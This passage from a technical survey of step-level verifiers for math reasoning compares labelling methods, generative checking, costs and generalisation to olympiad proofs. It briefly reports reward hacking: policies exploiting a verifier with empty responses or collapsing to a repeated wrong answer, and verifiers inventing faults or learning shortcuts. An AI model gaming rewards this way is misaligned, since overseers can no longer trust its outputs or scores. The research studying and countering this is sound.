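However, the equation holds for any two language models, even if neither has been trained on mathematics. It guarantees that the step rewards are consistent with the reward for the whole solution, but not that training has credited the right steps. The marble solution has the right answer, so training raises its total reward, and nothing in the loss singles out the third step. The model can learn to penalise digit-cancelling only from other solutions in which that method led to a wrong answer.

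Yuan's team trained verifiers on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and used them to choose among solutions to MATH500 problems. The implicit verifiers beat the team's own version of Math-Shepherd, whose step labels took 38.8 times as much computation to collect as an outcome verifier took to train. Adding Math-Shepherd step labels to the training brought no further improvement. The verifier may have already learned what these labels contain, or the labels may have been too noisy to help.

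In PRIME (2025), Cui and colleagues used the same log-ratio as a reward for reinforcement learning, and they released two verifiers of this kind called EurusPRM. The Qwen team found both weak at locating errors. The two verifiers averaged 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, and both rejected more than half of the sound solutions even on GSM8K. On Omni-MATH they accepted only 24.5% and 19.1% of sound solutions. Their best-of-8 accuracies, 61.6% and 62.0%, were the lowest of the open verifiers in the comparison.

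A badly chosen cut-off could explain some of these rejections, because a log-ratio isn't a probability that a step is correct. But the EurusPRM models also did poorly on best-of-8, where the cut-off has no effect. The Qwen team also gave partial solutions to an ordinary outcome verifier, which scored 38.9 on ProcessBench. That verifier has 72 billion parameters to EurusPRM's 7 billion, but its result shows that outcome training can produce step scores without the log-ratio.

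### How much a step changes the probability of the answer

Lee and colleagues, who had tested progress labels as a baseline, propose their own method of using a model's probabilities. They call it contrastive pointwise mutual information. It measures how much a step raises the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, then subtracts the average change for several wrong answers:

score = Δ log p(correct answer) − average of Δ log p(wrong answer).

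Here Δ is the value with the step minus the value without it. If a step raises the correct answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers a single wrong answer's from 0.1 to 0.05, its score is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. If a step doubles both probabilities, its score is zero.

The method needs an answer key but no continuations from each step. Lee's team used Qwen3-8B-Base to compute the probabilities, usually with four wrong answers sampled from the model, and averaged the score over four versions of the prompt. The team then rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier on them. A variant uses a rollout label for the first step, where the model's probabilities are noisiest. The last two columns show the resources used for labelling relative to rollouts.

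| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench | Best-of-8 on MATH500 (%) | Time | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Progress | 36.6 | 49.6 | 47.2 | 1.17 | 2.38 |
| Contrastive | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Contrastive with one rollout label | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The contrastive labels clearly take fewer resources to produce. Their large lead on PRMBench partly reflects weak baselines, since random guessing scores 50 on that test, the rollout baseline scored lower than that, and the progress baseline did no better than guessing. On ProcessBench, the plain contrastive labels scored slightly lower than progress labels. The result also depends on the training loss. When the researchers trained the verifiers to rank steps instead of scoring each one, rollout labels beat contrastive labels on ProcessBench, 37.9 to 35.6.

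The method needs the wrong answers because a step can make many answers more likely at once. With only the correct answer in the formula, the ProcessBench score was 15.5. Even the full formula wouldn't catch the bad step in the marble problem. "16/64 = 1/4" states the correct answer, so it should raise that answer's probability and earn a high score. Like rollouts, the method measures whether a step leads towards the answer, which even a false step can do.

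### Repeated judging without an answer key

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), first released as SPARK, used neither human labels nor known answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution 16 times, and the researchers took a majority vote on each step. For training, they randomly picked one check per solution from those that matched the majority at every step.

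They compared this with voting only on the verdict for the whole solution, and with self-critique, where the judge checks a solution once, criticises its own check and then writes a corrected version. Another set of labels came from a judge that was told the correct answer. The table shows the ProcessBench scores of 14-billion-parameter verifiers that give a verdict on each step without explaining it.

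| How the judge labelled the steps | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 |
| One check, knowing the correct answer | 66.4 |
| Vote on the whole solution | 66.6 |
| Vote on the whole solution, then self-critique | 66.9 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 |

Self-critique alone produced the smallest gain in the study. Voting on each step did slightly better than giving the judge the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that a judge given the answer tends to approve flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and to reject sound steps when it is wrong. Their explanation is plausible, but they seem to have compared 16 checks without the answer to one check with it. A vote among 16 checks with the answer would be a fairer test of whether providing it helps.

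The researchers also marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the machine labels. They agreed with the majority verdict on 89% of steps and with a single check on 76%. Voting on each step also helped when the judge was no larger than the verifier, raising the ProcessBench score from 61.8 to 65.1 with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge.

Reinforcement learning with a verifier that explains its verdicts raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests to 47.4%. The model reached 44.1% with a version of the verifier that gives no explanations, and 43.9% with rewards based on known answers. PRIME's published average is 43.6%, but it comes from a different training setup. Two of the six tests have only 30 problems each, so a single problem changes the score on either by more than three points. The verifier's rewards were its final verdicts on whole solutions, so the results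 don't show that rewarding individual steps caused the improvement.

### Scoring a batch of solutions together

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, don't ask a judge to write anything. Their method, uPRM, inserts a plus sign after each step before a suspected error and a minus sign after the suspected step itself. It then reads off the probabilities that a language model gives to these signs. If the suspected first error is at step j, its score is

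S(j) = log p⁻(j) + the sum of log p⁺(t) over all earlier steps t.

For the marble solution, suppose the model's probabilities for the plus sign after the four steps are 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90. The probability that the first error is at step three is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60, or 54%. The probability of no error is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90, or 32%, so step three is the most likely label.

uPRM scores about 13 solutions in one long text, each with its proposed labels, so the model sees the earlier solutions and their labels when it scores a later one. A verifier built from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, learns by reinforcement learning to propose labels that score highly together. After training, it marks each solution separately. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for ordinary training on human labels.

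On ProcessBench, the trained verifier averaged about 48, compared with 37 for the same model scoring one solution at a time. The improvement was largest on the olympiad problems, from 29.4 to 42.7 on OlympiadBench and from 26.6 to 39.8 on Omni-MATH. The Qwen team's smaller verifier, trained on PRM800K's human labels, still scored higher, at 56.5.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained on the PRM800K solutions with the labels removed. Lightman's team had used an answer key and an earlier verifier to select most of those solutions, so the training data still reflected some supervision. The method may work less well on an ordinary collection of solutions, where errors are rarer or less convincing.

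In a best-of-8 test, uPRM averaged 60.1% and the same model trained on human labels averaged 60.0%. Eight other verifiers, including two implicit ones from Yuan's team, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. So uPRM is competitive for choosing answers, but the test barely distinguishes between the verifiers.

After reinforcement learning with uPRM rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% accuracy on three tests, compared with 43.2% with rewards based on known answers. When the verifier trained on human labels was the only source of reward, training collapsed into empty or very short responses. Gadetsky's team then trained another verifier in the ordinary way on labels produced by uPRM. The empty responses disappeared, but the policy exploited this verifier in a different way. The labels therefore seem to matter more here than how the verifier was trained on them.

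### Errors that models share

Taking a majority vote makes a label more likely to match the judge's usual verdict on a step, so it helps only when that verdict is correct. If the judge's attempts are independent and each is right 70% of the time, a vote among 16 attempts is right about 95% of the time, but if each is right only 30% of the time, the vote is right about 5% of the time.

The rise from 76% to 89% agreement in Rahman and colleagues' hand-marked sample suggests that many of the judge's mistakes were occasional, so voting can remove them. About 87 of the 788 steps still had labels that disagreed with the researchers' marking. The researchers may have marked some of these incorrectly. Others are probably steps that the judge usually gets wrong, and more votes would only make those labels look more certain.

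Two experiments show that answers or labels can agree without being correct. Rahman's team rewarded a policy for giving the most common answer among its 16 solutions. At first this worked about as well as using known answers, but after 150 training steps it collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Gadetsky and colleagues found that their joint score could be high when every solution in a batch had the same kind of label, such as "the first step is wrong" or "no error". They had to add a penalty that applies when these two labels make up more than about three-quarters of a batch. The penalty prevents the labels from collapsing in this way, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently about one kind of step.

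Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods fail for different reasons. The Qwen team's filter combines a judge's reading of a step with a test of whether solutions continued from that step reach a known answer. It can still miss an error that happens to lead to the right answer. Rollouts from the digit-cancelling step reach the known answer, so if the judge misses the error too, the filter keeps the solution as a sound example. Qwen models also did the judging in all three projects and wrote the solutions for two of them. Models with similar training data may well miss the same errors, so a judge from another family, or a formal proof checker where one applies, would be a more independent check.

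Researchers could measure the problem by having experts check steps on which all 16 verdicts agree. If a judge were right 70% of the time on every step and its errors were independent, all 16 verdicts would be wrong on about four steps in a billion. Finding even a few unanimous mistakes among several hundred steps would show that the errors are not independent. The share of such steps would indicate how many mistakes voting cannot remove.

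## Verifiers that write out their checking

Most step verifiers read a step and immediately output a number, whereas a judge model can write out its checking. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about a step, sometimes runs a short program to test the step, and then gives a verdict. It uses much more computation than a conventional verifier, and more still if users have it check the same step several times.

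### Turning a written check into a score

In their survey, Zheng and colleagues call the two stages "think" and "judge". The second stage usually ends in a single word, "Yes" or "No". A language model gives a probability to every word it might write next, so the probability of "Yes" can serve as the step's score:

r = p(Yes | problem, solution so far, written analysis).

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, score steps this way. (Their verifier is unrelated to the similarly named GPRM.) Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, have their verifier, ThinkPRM, analyse the whole solution. They then add the question "Is the solution correct?" and calculate

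r = p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)].

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75.

In practice most scores are close to 0 or 1, as Khalifa and colleagues found, because an analysis that has just called a step wrong leaves little room for a "yes". Such a score hides the verifier's uncertainty, since a second attempt might produce a different analysis and the opposite verdict. Zhao's team therefore samples N analyses of each step and averages their scores:

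r = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N.

A step counts as correct if the average score across its checks is at least 0.5. The team calls this majority voting, although a real majority vote can give a different result. For example, scores of 0.98, 0.45 and 0.40 average 0.61, so the step is accepted, but a majority vote would reject it because two of the three scores are below 0.5. When nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, the two methods seldom give different results.

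Running code makes arithmetic reliable, but a program tests only the claim it was written to test. In the marble problem, a script that compares 16/64 with 1/4 returns "true", which appears to support the digit-cancelling step. To find the fault, the verifier has to check whether the rule works in general, for instance by trying it on 13/36.

### Where the written checks come from

Zhao's team started with the 7,500 training problems in MATH. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote up to 2,048 solutions to each problem, and the team dropped problems for which it had found no right answer or no wrong one. A second model then wrote between 32 and 128 continuations from each step, with the most for the hardest problems. Instead of using hard labels, the team compared success rates:

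P = success rate after the step / success rate before it.

A step counted as correct if P, the success rate after the step divided by the rate before it, was at least 0.8. If the success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.30, P is 0.5 and the step counts as wrong, though its hard label would be 1. This is close to the progress that Setlur and colleagues reward, but they use the difference between the two rates instead of the ratio. The resulting verifier scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.2 for one trained on hard labels. Raising the cut-off to 1 lowered the score to 72.3, perhaps because sampling noise makes many sound steps look slightly harmful.

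QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote an analysis and a Python script for each step and received the script's output before giving its verdict. A consensus filter like the Qwen team's compared the success-rate labels with a judge model's labels, removing about 51% of the candidates and leaving 23,000 examples.

Khalifa's team fine-tuned its verifiers on only 1,000 written checks, which cover about 8,000 steps, or roughly 1% of the labels in PRM800K. An earlier version of QwQ wrote checks of PRM800K solutions, and the team kept those that matched the human label on every step, were in the right format, and were no longer than 4,096 tokens. Fine-tuning the largest verifier took 4.5 hours on one processor.

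The length was limited because reasoning models that haven't been trained to check solutions are often poor verifiers. Some solve the problem again instead of checking the solution, and others repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave no usable verdict in more than half of cases before training and in about 2% afterwards.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried a looser filter, which kept a check if its last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. It kept 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 for the stricter filter, but the verifier trained on them did clearly worse in beam search. A check can reach the right overall verdict through a bad argument. In one example from the paper, an untrained model flags several steps of a geometry solution as doubtful, then accepts the solution "with some reservations" because it judges the answer to be correct.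 The stricter filter has a similar weakness for individual steps, because the human labels record whether a step is wrong but not why.

### Small verifiers against large ones

The table gives ProcessBench F1 scores reported by Zhao's team. The "direct" verifier was trained on the same data as GenPRM-7B but gives its verdicts without writing an analysis.

| Verifier | One check | Eight checks |
|---|---|---|
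| Direct verifier, 7B | 60.0 | – |
| GenPRM-1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | – |
| QwQ-32B as a judge | 83.7 | – |

With eight checks per step, the 7B verifier beats a conventional 72B verifier, and the 1.5B verifier beats GPT-4o, which scored 61.9 as a judge. The smaller model doesn't necessarily use less computation, though. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. If a solution has 500 tokens and each written check of it has 2,000, eight checks by the 7B model take about three times as much computation as one reading by the 72B model.

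Writing an analysis raised the 7B verifier's score by 15.2 points, and repeating the check eight times added another 5.3. Having the verifier also write and run programs helped less, raising its score with eight checks from 79.3 to 80.5. A version trained on code alone scored 69.6.

QwQ-32B, which wrote the training analyses, did better than all the verifiers trained on them, even when those verifiers used eight checks. Training therefore seems to have given the smaller models only part of QwQ-32B's ability to judge reasoning.

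ThinkPRM-14B's published scores of 87.3 on OlympiadBench and 85.7 on Omni-MATH seem to measure only its yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. Random guessing scores 39.1 and 32.7 in the same table, which is far too high for guessing the position of an error. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) list the same verifier at 53.9 and 52.9 on the usual test. Its average over all four parts is 59.1, slightly better than the 56.5 of the Qwen team's verifier trained on PRM800K. ThinkPRM is twice as large but needed only a small fraction of the labels.

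In guided search on 100 MATH problems, ThinkPRM-1.5B beat a conventional verifier with 8 billion parameters by more than 7 percentage points. It also did better than conventional verifiers on physics and programming questions, although it was trained only on mathematics.

### Learning to check steps from the final verdict

GenPRM and ThinkPRM both learned from step labels. Fan and colleagues trained a verifier without them, using TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision). The model reads a problem and a solution, writes an analysis, labels each step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It gets a reward of 1 if this prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, with no reward for the step labels themselves.

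Each solution gets a group of checks, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from the reward of each check. If six out of eight predictions are right, every token, including those in the analysis and step labels, gets +0.25 in the six correct checks and −0.75 in the other two. This is meant to make careful checking more likely, because checks that find real errors should end in the right prediction more often.

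Fan's team trained two models on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems. On ProcessBench, Qwen3-4B-Thinking rose from 60.3 to 85.2 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7. The score of 85.2 was the highest of any trained verifier in the comparison, behind only the general model o1-mini at 87.9. Earlier methods that learn from final answers did much worse with the same starting model. For example, an implicit verifier of the kind Yuan's team proposed reached 41.5 with 197,000 solutions.

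Some of the 25-point rise may come from learning how to mark solutions. Before training, the thinking model scored 52.1 on the grade-school GSM8K cases but 70.1 on the harder MATH cases. A model that can follow the harder solutions should be able to follow the easier ones, so its low GSM8K score probably came more from inconsistent marking than from weak mathematical ability.

Two control experiments support the idea that the improvement comes from the written analysis. When Fan and colleagues had the Instruct model output labels without an analysis, training raised its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with the analysis. They also trained the same model to solve problems instead of checking solutions. Its accuracy on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 53.3% to 55.8%, but its ProcessBench score fell by a point. TIPS left the AIME score unchanged.

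### The information argument and its limits

Fan and colleagues explain the result with information theory. Let D be whether the final answer is right and Y the true labels of the steps. R is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything, and Z is the analysis it writes. H measures uncertainty in bits, and I measures how many bits one thing reveals about another. If the model's final prediction is wrong with probability P_e, then

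I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R),

where H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability P_e.

Before the model writes its analysis, its uncertainty about the answer is H(D | R). Afterwards it predicts the answer with few errors, so the analysis must have supplied most of the missing information. That information must be about the steps, except for any uncertainty about the answer that remains when every step label is known. The last term measures this remaining uncertainty.

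Suppose the model initially assigns a 50% chance to the answer being right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If its final prediction is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the step labels would predict whether the answer is right with 5% error, the third term is about 0.29 bits. The analysis must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.29 = 0.24 bits of information about the steps.

This is a weak guarantee. The bound is at most 1 bit, because D has only two values, while the position of the first error in a ten-step solution can carry up to 3.5 bits. The analysis could also satisfy the bound without examining any step. If the model solved the problem again and compared the two answers, it would learn that the solution contains an error somewhere, which counts as information about the steps. The evidence that TIPS teaches a model to locate errors must therefore come from the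 experiments.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at predicting whether the answer was right, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures. Fan's team suspects that the weaker model learned a shortcut to the final verdict. They recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the responses get shorter, which requires no step labels.

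The reward can also discourage accurate step labels. A check of the marble solution loses its reward if it finds the invalid third step and concludes that the answer must be wrong. Solutions with an invalid step and a correct answer are more common on harder problems. Step labels and outcomes can also disagree when a model uses tools to carry out a task, because the model may take only correct steps and still fail by leaving something out. On a test of such tasks, TIPS improved the average rate of finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model.

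The written explanations are less reliable than the labels. Two annotators with doctoral-level training examined 60 checks by the Instruct model trained with TIPS. The model located the first error correctly in 47, but its explanation was right in only 38 of those. The more accurate labels did little to improve the choice of answers. In a best-of-8 test, the trained thinking model averaged 73.3%, the untrained one 72.8%, and majority voting 67.8%.

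### Checking whether the reported faults are real

An explanation that nobody checks can be invented. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, met this problem when they trained a verifier for written proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a key. Their verifier lists the faults in a proof and gives the whole proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Experts scored a sample of proofs for training. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

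1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier that gives a bad proof a 0 earns the full reward, even if it made up every fault it lists. The team therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating removes the incentive to support a correct score with invented faults.

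The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so some of the rise may not reflect better analyses.

The verifier then rewards a prover, a model that writes proofs. The prover also has to assess its own work, and its total reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If a proof deserves 0, the prover still receives 0.24 if it describes the proof's faults accurately, but nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and its new proofs become training data for the verifier.

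To label proofs, Shao and colleagues run the verifier many times on each one and have the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no genuine fault turns up, it gets a 1. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgments.

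This procedure can find errors that a majority vote would miss. Suppose the verifier detects a subtle fault in only 20% of its attempts. With 16 attempts per proof, a majority would detect the fault in about one in 700 proofs, whereas at least one attempt would detect it 97% of the time. Without the meta-verifier, however, acting on a single report would cause many false alarms. If the verifier reports a nonexistent fault in 5% of its checks of a sound proof, 16 checks produce at least one false alarm 56% of the time. A meta-verifier that rejects nine out of ten such reports would reduce this to about 8%. More attempts don't help if the verifier never detects the fault or the meta-verifier always rejects the report.

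For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged its proofs for three competitions and accepted complete proofs for 20 of 24 problems, including five of the six from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. The experts' judgments are better evidence than the paper's charts of how proofs improve through revision, which were scored by the team's own verifier. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, so it may miss the same mistakes in both roles.

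### What repeated checks cost

If a solver writes 64 candidate solutions of 20 steps each and a generative verifier checks every step eight times, it makes

64 × 20 × 8 = 10,240 checks.

The written checks used to train ThinkPRM average about 110 tokens per step. At that length, the 10,240 checks would take about 1.1 million tokens, while a conventional verifier would only need to read the 64 solutions once. The same number of tokens would be enough to generate about 1,100 more solutions of 1,000 tokens each. On problems from a 2023 American competition, Zhao's team found that generating more solutions and taking a majority vote was the better use of a small computing budget, and that additional checks were worthwhile only with a large one.

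Many of the 10,240 checks are wasted on solutions that have no chance of being chosen. The verifier could instead check every step twice, keep the best 16 solutions, and run the other six checks per step only on those. That takes 2,560 + 1,920 = 4,480 checks, less than half as many, but it risks dropping a good solution early.

In *GICA*, Amiri, V and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler deciding which slot machines to keep playing. Their method directs its checks to where they are most useful for identifying the best candidates, and shares information between related steps in different solutions. In tests on three sets of mathematics problems, it matched the accuracy of checking everything. It made 4.6 times fewer calls to the verifier than competing bandit methods and ran 4.5 times faster. Those methods already skip many checks, so the saving compared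 with making all 10,240 is probably larger.

### Which errors more computation removes

Repeated checks, like votes among a judge model's verdicts, remove only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next. *Heimdall* (2025) notes that scores based on few checks fluctuate. How much the extra checks help depends on the mix of steps. Suppose a verifier finds some steps easy, some difficult and some misleading:

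| Kind of step | Share of steps | One check is right | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Difficult | 20% | 60% | 73% |
| Misleading | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| All steps | 100% | 77% | 85% |

As the number of checks grows, accuracy approaches 90%, because the verifier ends up right about every easy and difficult step and wrong about every misleading one. Most of the gain comes from the first few checks. Similarly, when Khalifa and colleagues used ThinkPRM-14B to choose answers, eight checks were hardly better than four.

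A longer or better analysis can do more than averaging, because it changes the chance that a single check is right. The direct verifier and GenPRM-7B differ by 15 points with one check each, so averaging can't explain the gap. Khalifa's team also made ThinkPRM continue its analysis with prompts such as "Let me double check". On 200 Omni-MATH cases its accuracy improved, while the untrained judge got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. Yet for the same number of tokens, separate checks did as well as one extended check or slightly better. One reason may be that a verifier tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. The team noticed that after marking one step wrong, ThinkPRM became more likely to mark the next ones wrong too.

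Written reasoning also seems to help a verifier with unfamiliar problems. GenPRM was trained only on MATH problems, and repeating its checks helped more on the harder parts of ProcessBench than on the easier ones. But models can have much of this ability before they are trained as verifiers. QwQ-32B scored 83.7 without that training. Further training can also reduce the ability. When Khalifa and colleagues increased ThinkPRM's training set from 1,000 written checks to 65,000, all on mathematics, it became better at choosing answers to MATH problems but worse on other subjects.

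## Accuracy on harder problems and on solutions by other models

Experts can mark the steps of an easy problem quickly but need hours for an olympiad proof, so a verifier trained on easy problems would be much more useful if it also worked on hard ones. Such verifiers do work to some extent on harder problems from the same dataset. However, the best open step verifiers miss most of the errors in recent olympiad proofs by frontier models. Those proofs differ from the training data in several ways at once, and only a few experiments separate the effects of these differences.

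### From easier to harder MATH problems

The MATH dataset grades its problems from level 1 to level 5. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (NeurIPS 2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues treated levels 1 to 3 as problems that people can supervise and levels 4 and 5 as problems they can't. They fine-tuned solvers, Llemma models with 7 and 34 billion parameters, on PRM800K solutions to the easier problems. They also trained verifiers of both sizes on the step labels and final answers for those problems. They then had the solvers write 1,024 solutions to each MATH500 problem and took a vote among the solutions, weighted by the verifiers' scores.

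| Solver | Verifier | Levels 1–3, majority vote (%) | Levels 1–3, weighted vote (%) | Levels 4–5, majority vote (%) | Levels 4–5, weighted vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 56.8 | 63.2 | 19.2 | 24.1 |
| 7B | 34B | 56.8 | 66.5 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| 34B | 7B | 68.5 | 72.7 | 26.4 | 30.7 |
| 34B | 34B | 68.5 | 74.4 | 26.4 | 32.6 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the verifiers helped more on the harder problems. This is true in relative terms, since the last pair raised accuracy by 23% on levels 4 and 5 and by 9% on levels 1 to 3, but the gains in percentage points are about the same. The verifiers still worked on problems harder than any they had trained on. However, the study compares them with majority voting, not with a verifier trained on all five levels, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they lost by not training on the harder problems.

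The verifiers were less reliable when used to pick a single solution. With the two 34B models, best-of-N solved 27.0% of the harder problems, barely more than majority voting. It did slightly worse than majority voting on the easier problems, so difficulty doesn't explain its weak performance.

Reinforcement learning gave weaker evidence. A 7B model solved 14.1% of the harder test problems after training on the easier questions with an answer key, and 14.9% after training on questions of every level with rewards from the verifier. In a second version, with different training solutions and Math-Shepherd labels, it solved 15.3% and 16.0%. MATH500 has about 262 problems at levels 4 and 5, so each gain is about two problems. Another algorithm, which learns from pairs of better and worse solutions, did worse with practice on all levels (10.7%) than with practice on only the easier ones (16.0%).

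The best 7B model reached 34.0% on the whole test, ahead of 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all levels. Most of its improvement over its starting point came from the easier problems. Its accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on those and from 14.9% to 16.0% on the harder ones.

"Harder" here means a higher level in the same dataset, with the same kind of short answer. The difference in difficulty may not be large. A 34B solver fine-tuned only on the easier PRM800K solutions answered 24.8% of the whole test correctly in single attempts, compared with 25.6% for one fine-tuned on all levels. Sun and colleagues suspect that the solvers learned little more than a format from this data. With better training solutions, the difference in accuracy was larger, at 32.2% compared with 35.4%.

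Outcome verifiers trained on introductory programming exercises also improved results on interview-level problems. A 34B model solved 6.0% of these problems in one attempt and 10.7% when the verifier chose among 16 attempts.

### Olympiad proofs and strict grading

Pandit, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce built *Hard2Verify* from 80 problems released by ten competitions between July 2024 and July 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the benchmark's 200 solutions, which contain 1,860 steps in total. Of these solutions, 78.5% are open-ended, so a verifier can't simply compare an answer with a memorised one. Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours marking the solutions.

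The grading is strict, and annotators marked 42% of the steps wrong. A step is wrong if it contains a mistake, leaves out a case or applies a theorem without meeting its conditions. It is also wrong if it builds on an earlier wrong step, even if its own reasoning is sound. This last rule suits proofs, where one gap can invalidate everything after it, but it puts a verifier at a disadvantage if it was trained to judge each step on its own merits. The task of finding the first error, which is set up as in ProcessBench, largely avoids this problem.

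The table's ProcessBench scores for the step verifiers come from the Qwen team. The last two columns refer to separate verdicts on each step.

| Verifier | ProcessBench F1 | First-error F1 on *Hard2Verify* | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 | 51.6 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 | 87.1 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 89.5 | 22.1 |
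| Llama-3.3-70B as a judge | 58.0 | 2.5 | 98.4 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge | – | 39.3 | 97.5 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | – | 52.5 | 88.2 | 78.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B as a judge | – | 60.6 | 94.5 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5 as a judge | – | 69.7 | 94.4 | 78.7 |

The percentages for the two Qwen verifiers fit a sample of 18 sound and 82 flawed solutions, about half of the benchmark. The researchers may have used the rest to choose cut-offs. With only 18 sound solutions, one verdict changes the acceptance rate by more than five points. But the small sample can't explain the fall from 78.3 to 37.3, because the larger Qwen verifier's F1 would have been only 44 even if it had accepted all 18.

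That verifier rejected 78% of the flawed solutions but located the first error in only 28% of them, so it flagged the wrong step in most of its correct rejections. It also rejected 44% of the sound solutions. Solutions average about nine steps, so a verifier that flags even one correct step in ten will reject many sound solutions.

Weaker judge models fail in a simpler way, by accepting almost everything. Pandit's team examined errors that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B missed and found that it often accepted claims that were only partly proved. In one proof, Gemini showed that two expressions are equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere. In another, Claude divided the problem into cases and omitted one. Such proofs may contain no calculation that looks wrong, so a verifier has to work out what a complete argument would require to find what is missing.

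The scores also depend on the prompt. When the judges labelled every step and the researchers took the first one marked wrong, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Longer reasoning helped more reliably. On the step-by-step task, gpt-oss-20B scored 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting and 70.9 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 of the shorter checks brought no real improvement, which suggests that the model missed the same errors each time.

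### Later tests on proofs

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to catch about 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*. They ran the judge eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it, a rule that *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) had applied to whole proofs. This rule also raises more false alarms, so the 90% isn't comparable with GPT-5's 78.7% from a single run.

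Their own method reduces false alarms. A language model first rewrites the proof as separate blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each block separately, and a final pass filters out reported faults that don't matter. With eight runs, the method found about as many errors as ordinary judging but flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof.

In one example, a proof shows that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma relies on all the set's nonzero members having the same sign, which doesn't follow. The rewriting helps by putting these two statements, which are far apart in the full proof, side by side in the lemma's block.

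Research mathematics was harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. After eight runs, both their method and ordinary judging still missed roughly 40% of these errors. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, although some may have been valid. On 16 machine-written proofs with 24 errors reported by expert referees, one run of their method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for ordinary judging. About three-quarters of each method's objections were correct.

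In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 machine-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Because the first error in a long proof is often minor, the experts read every proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation.

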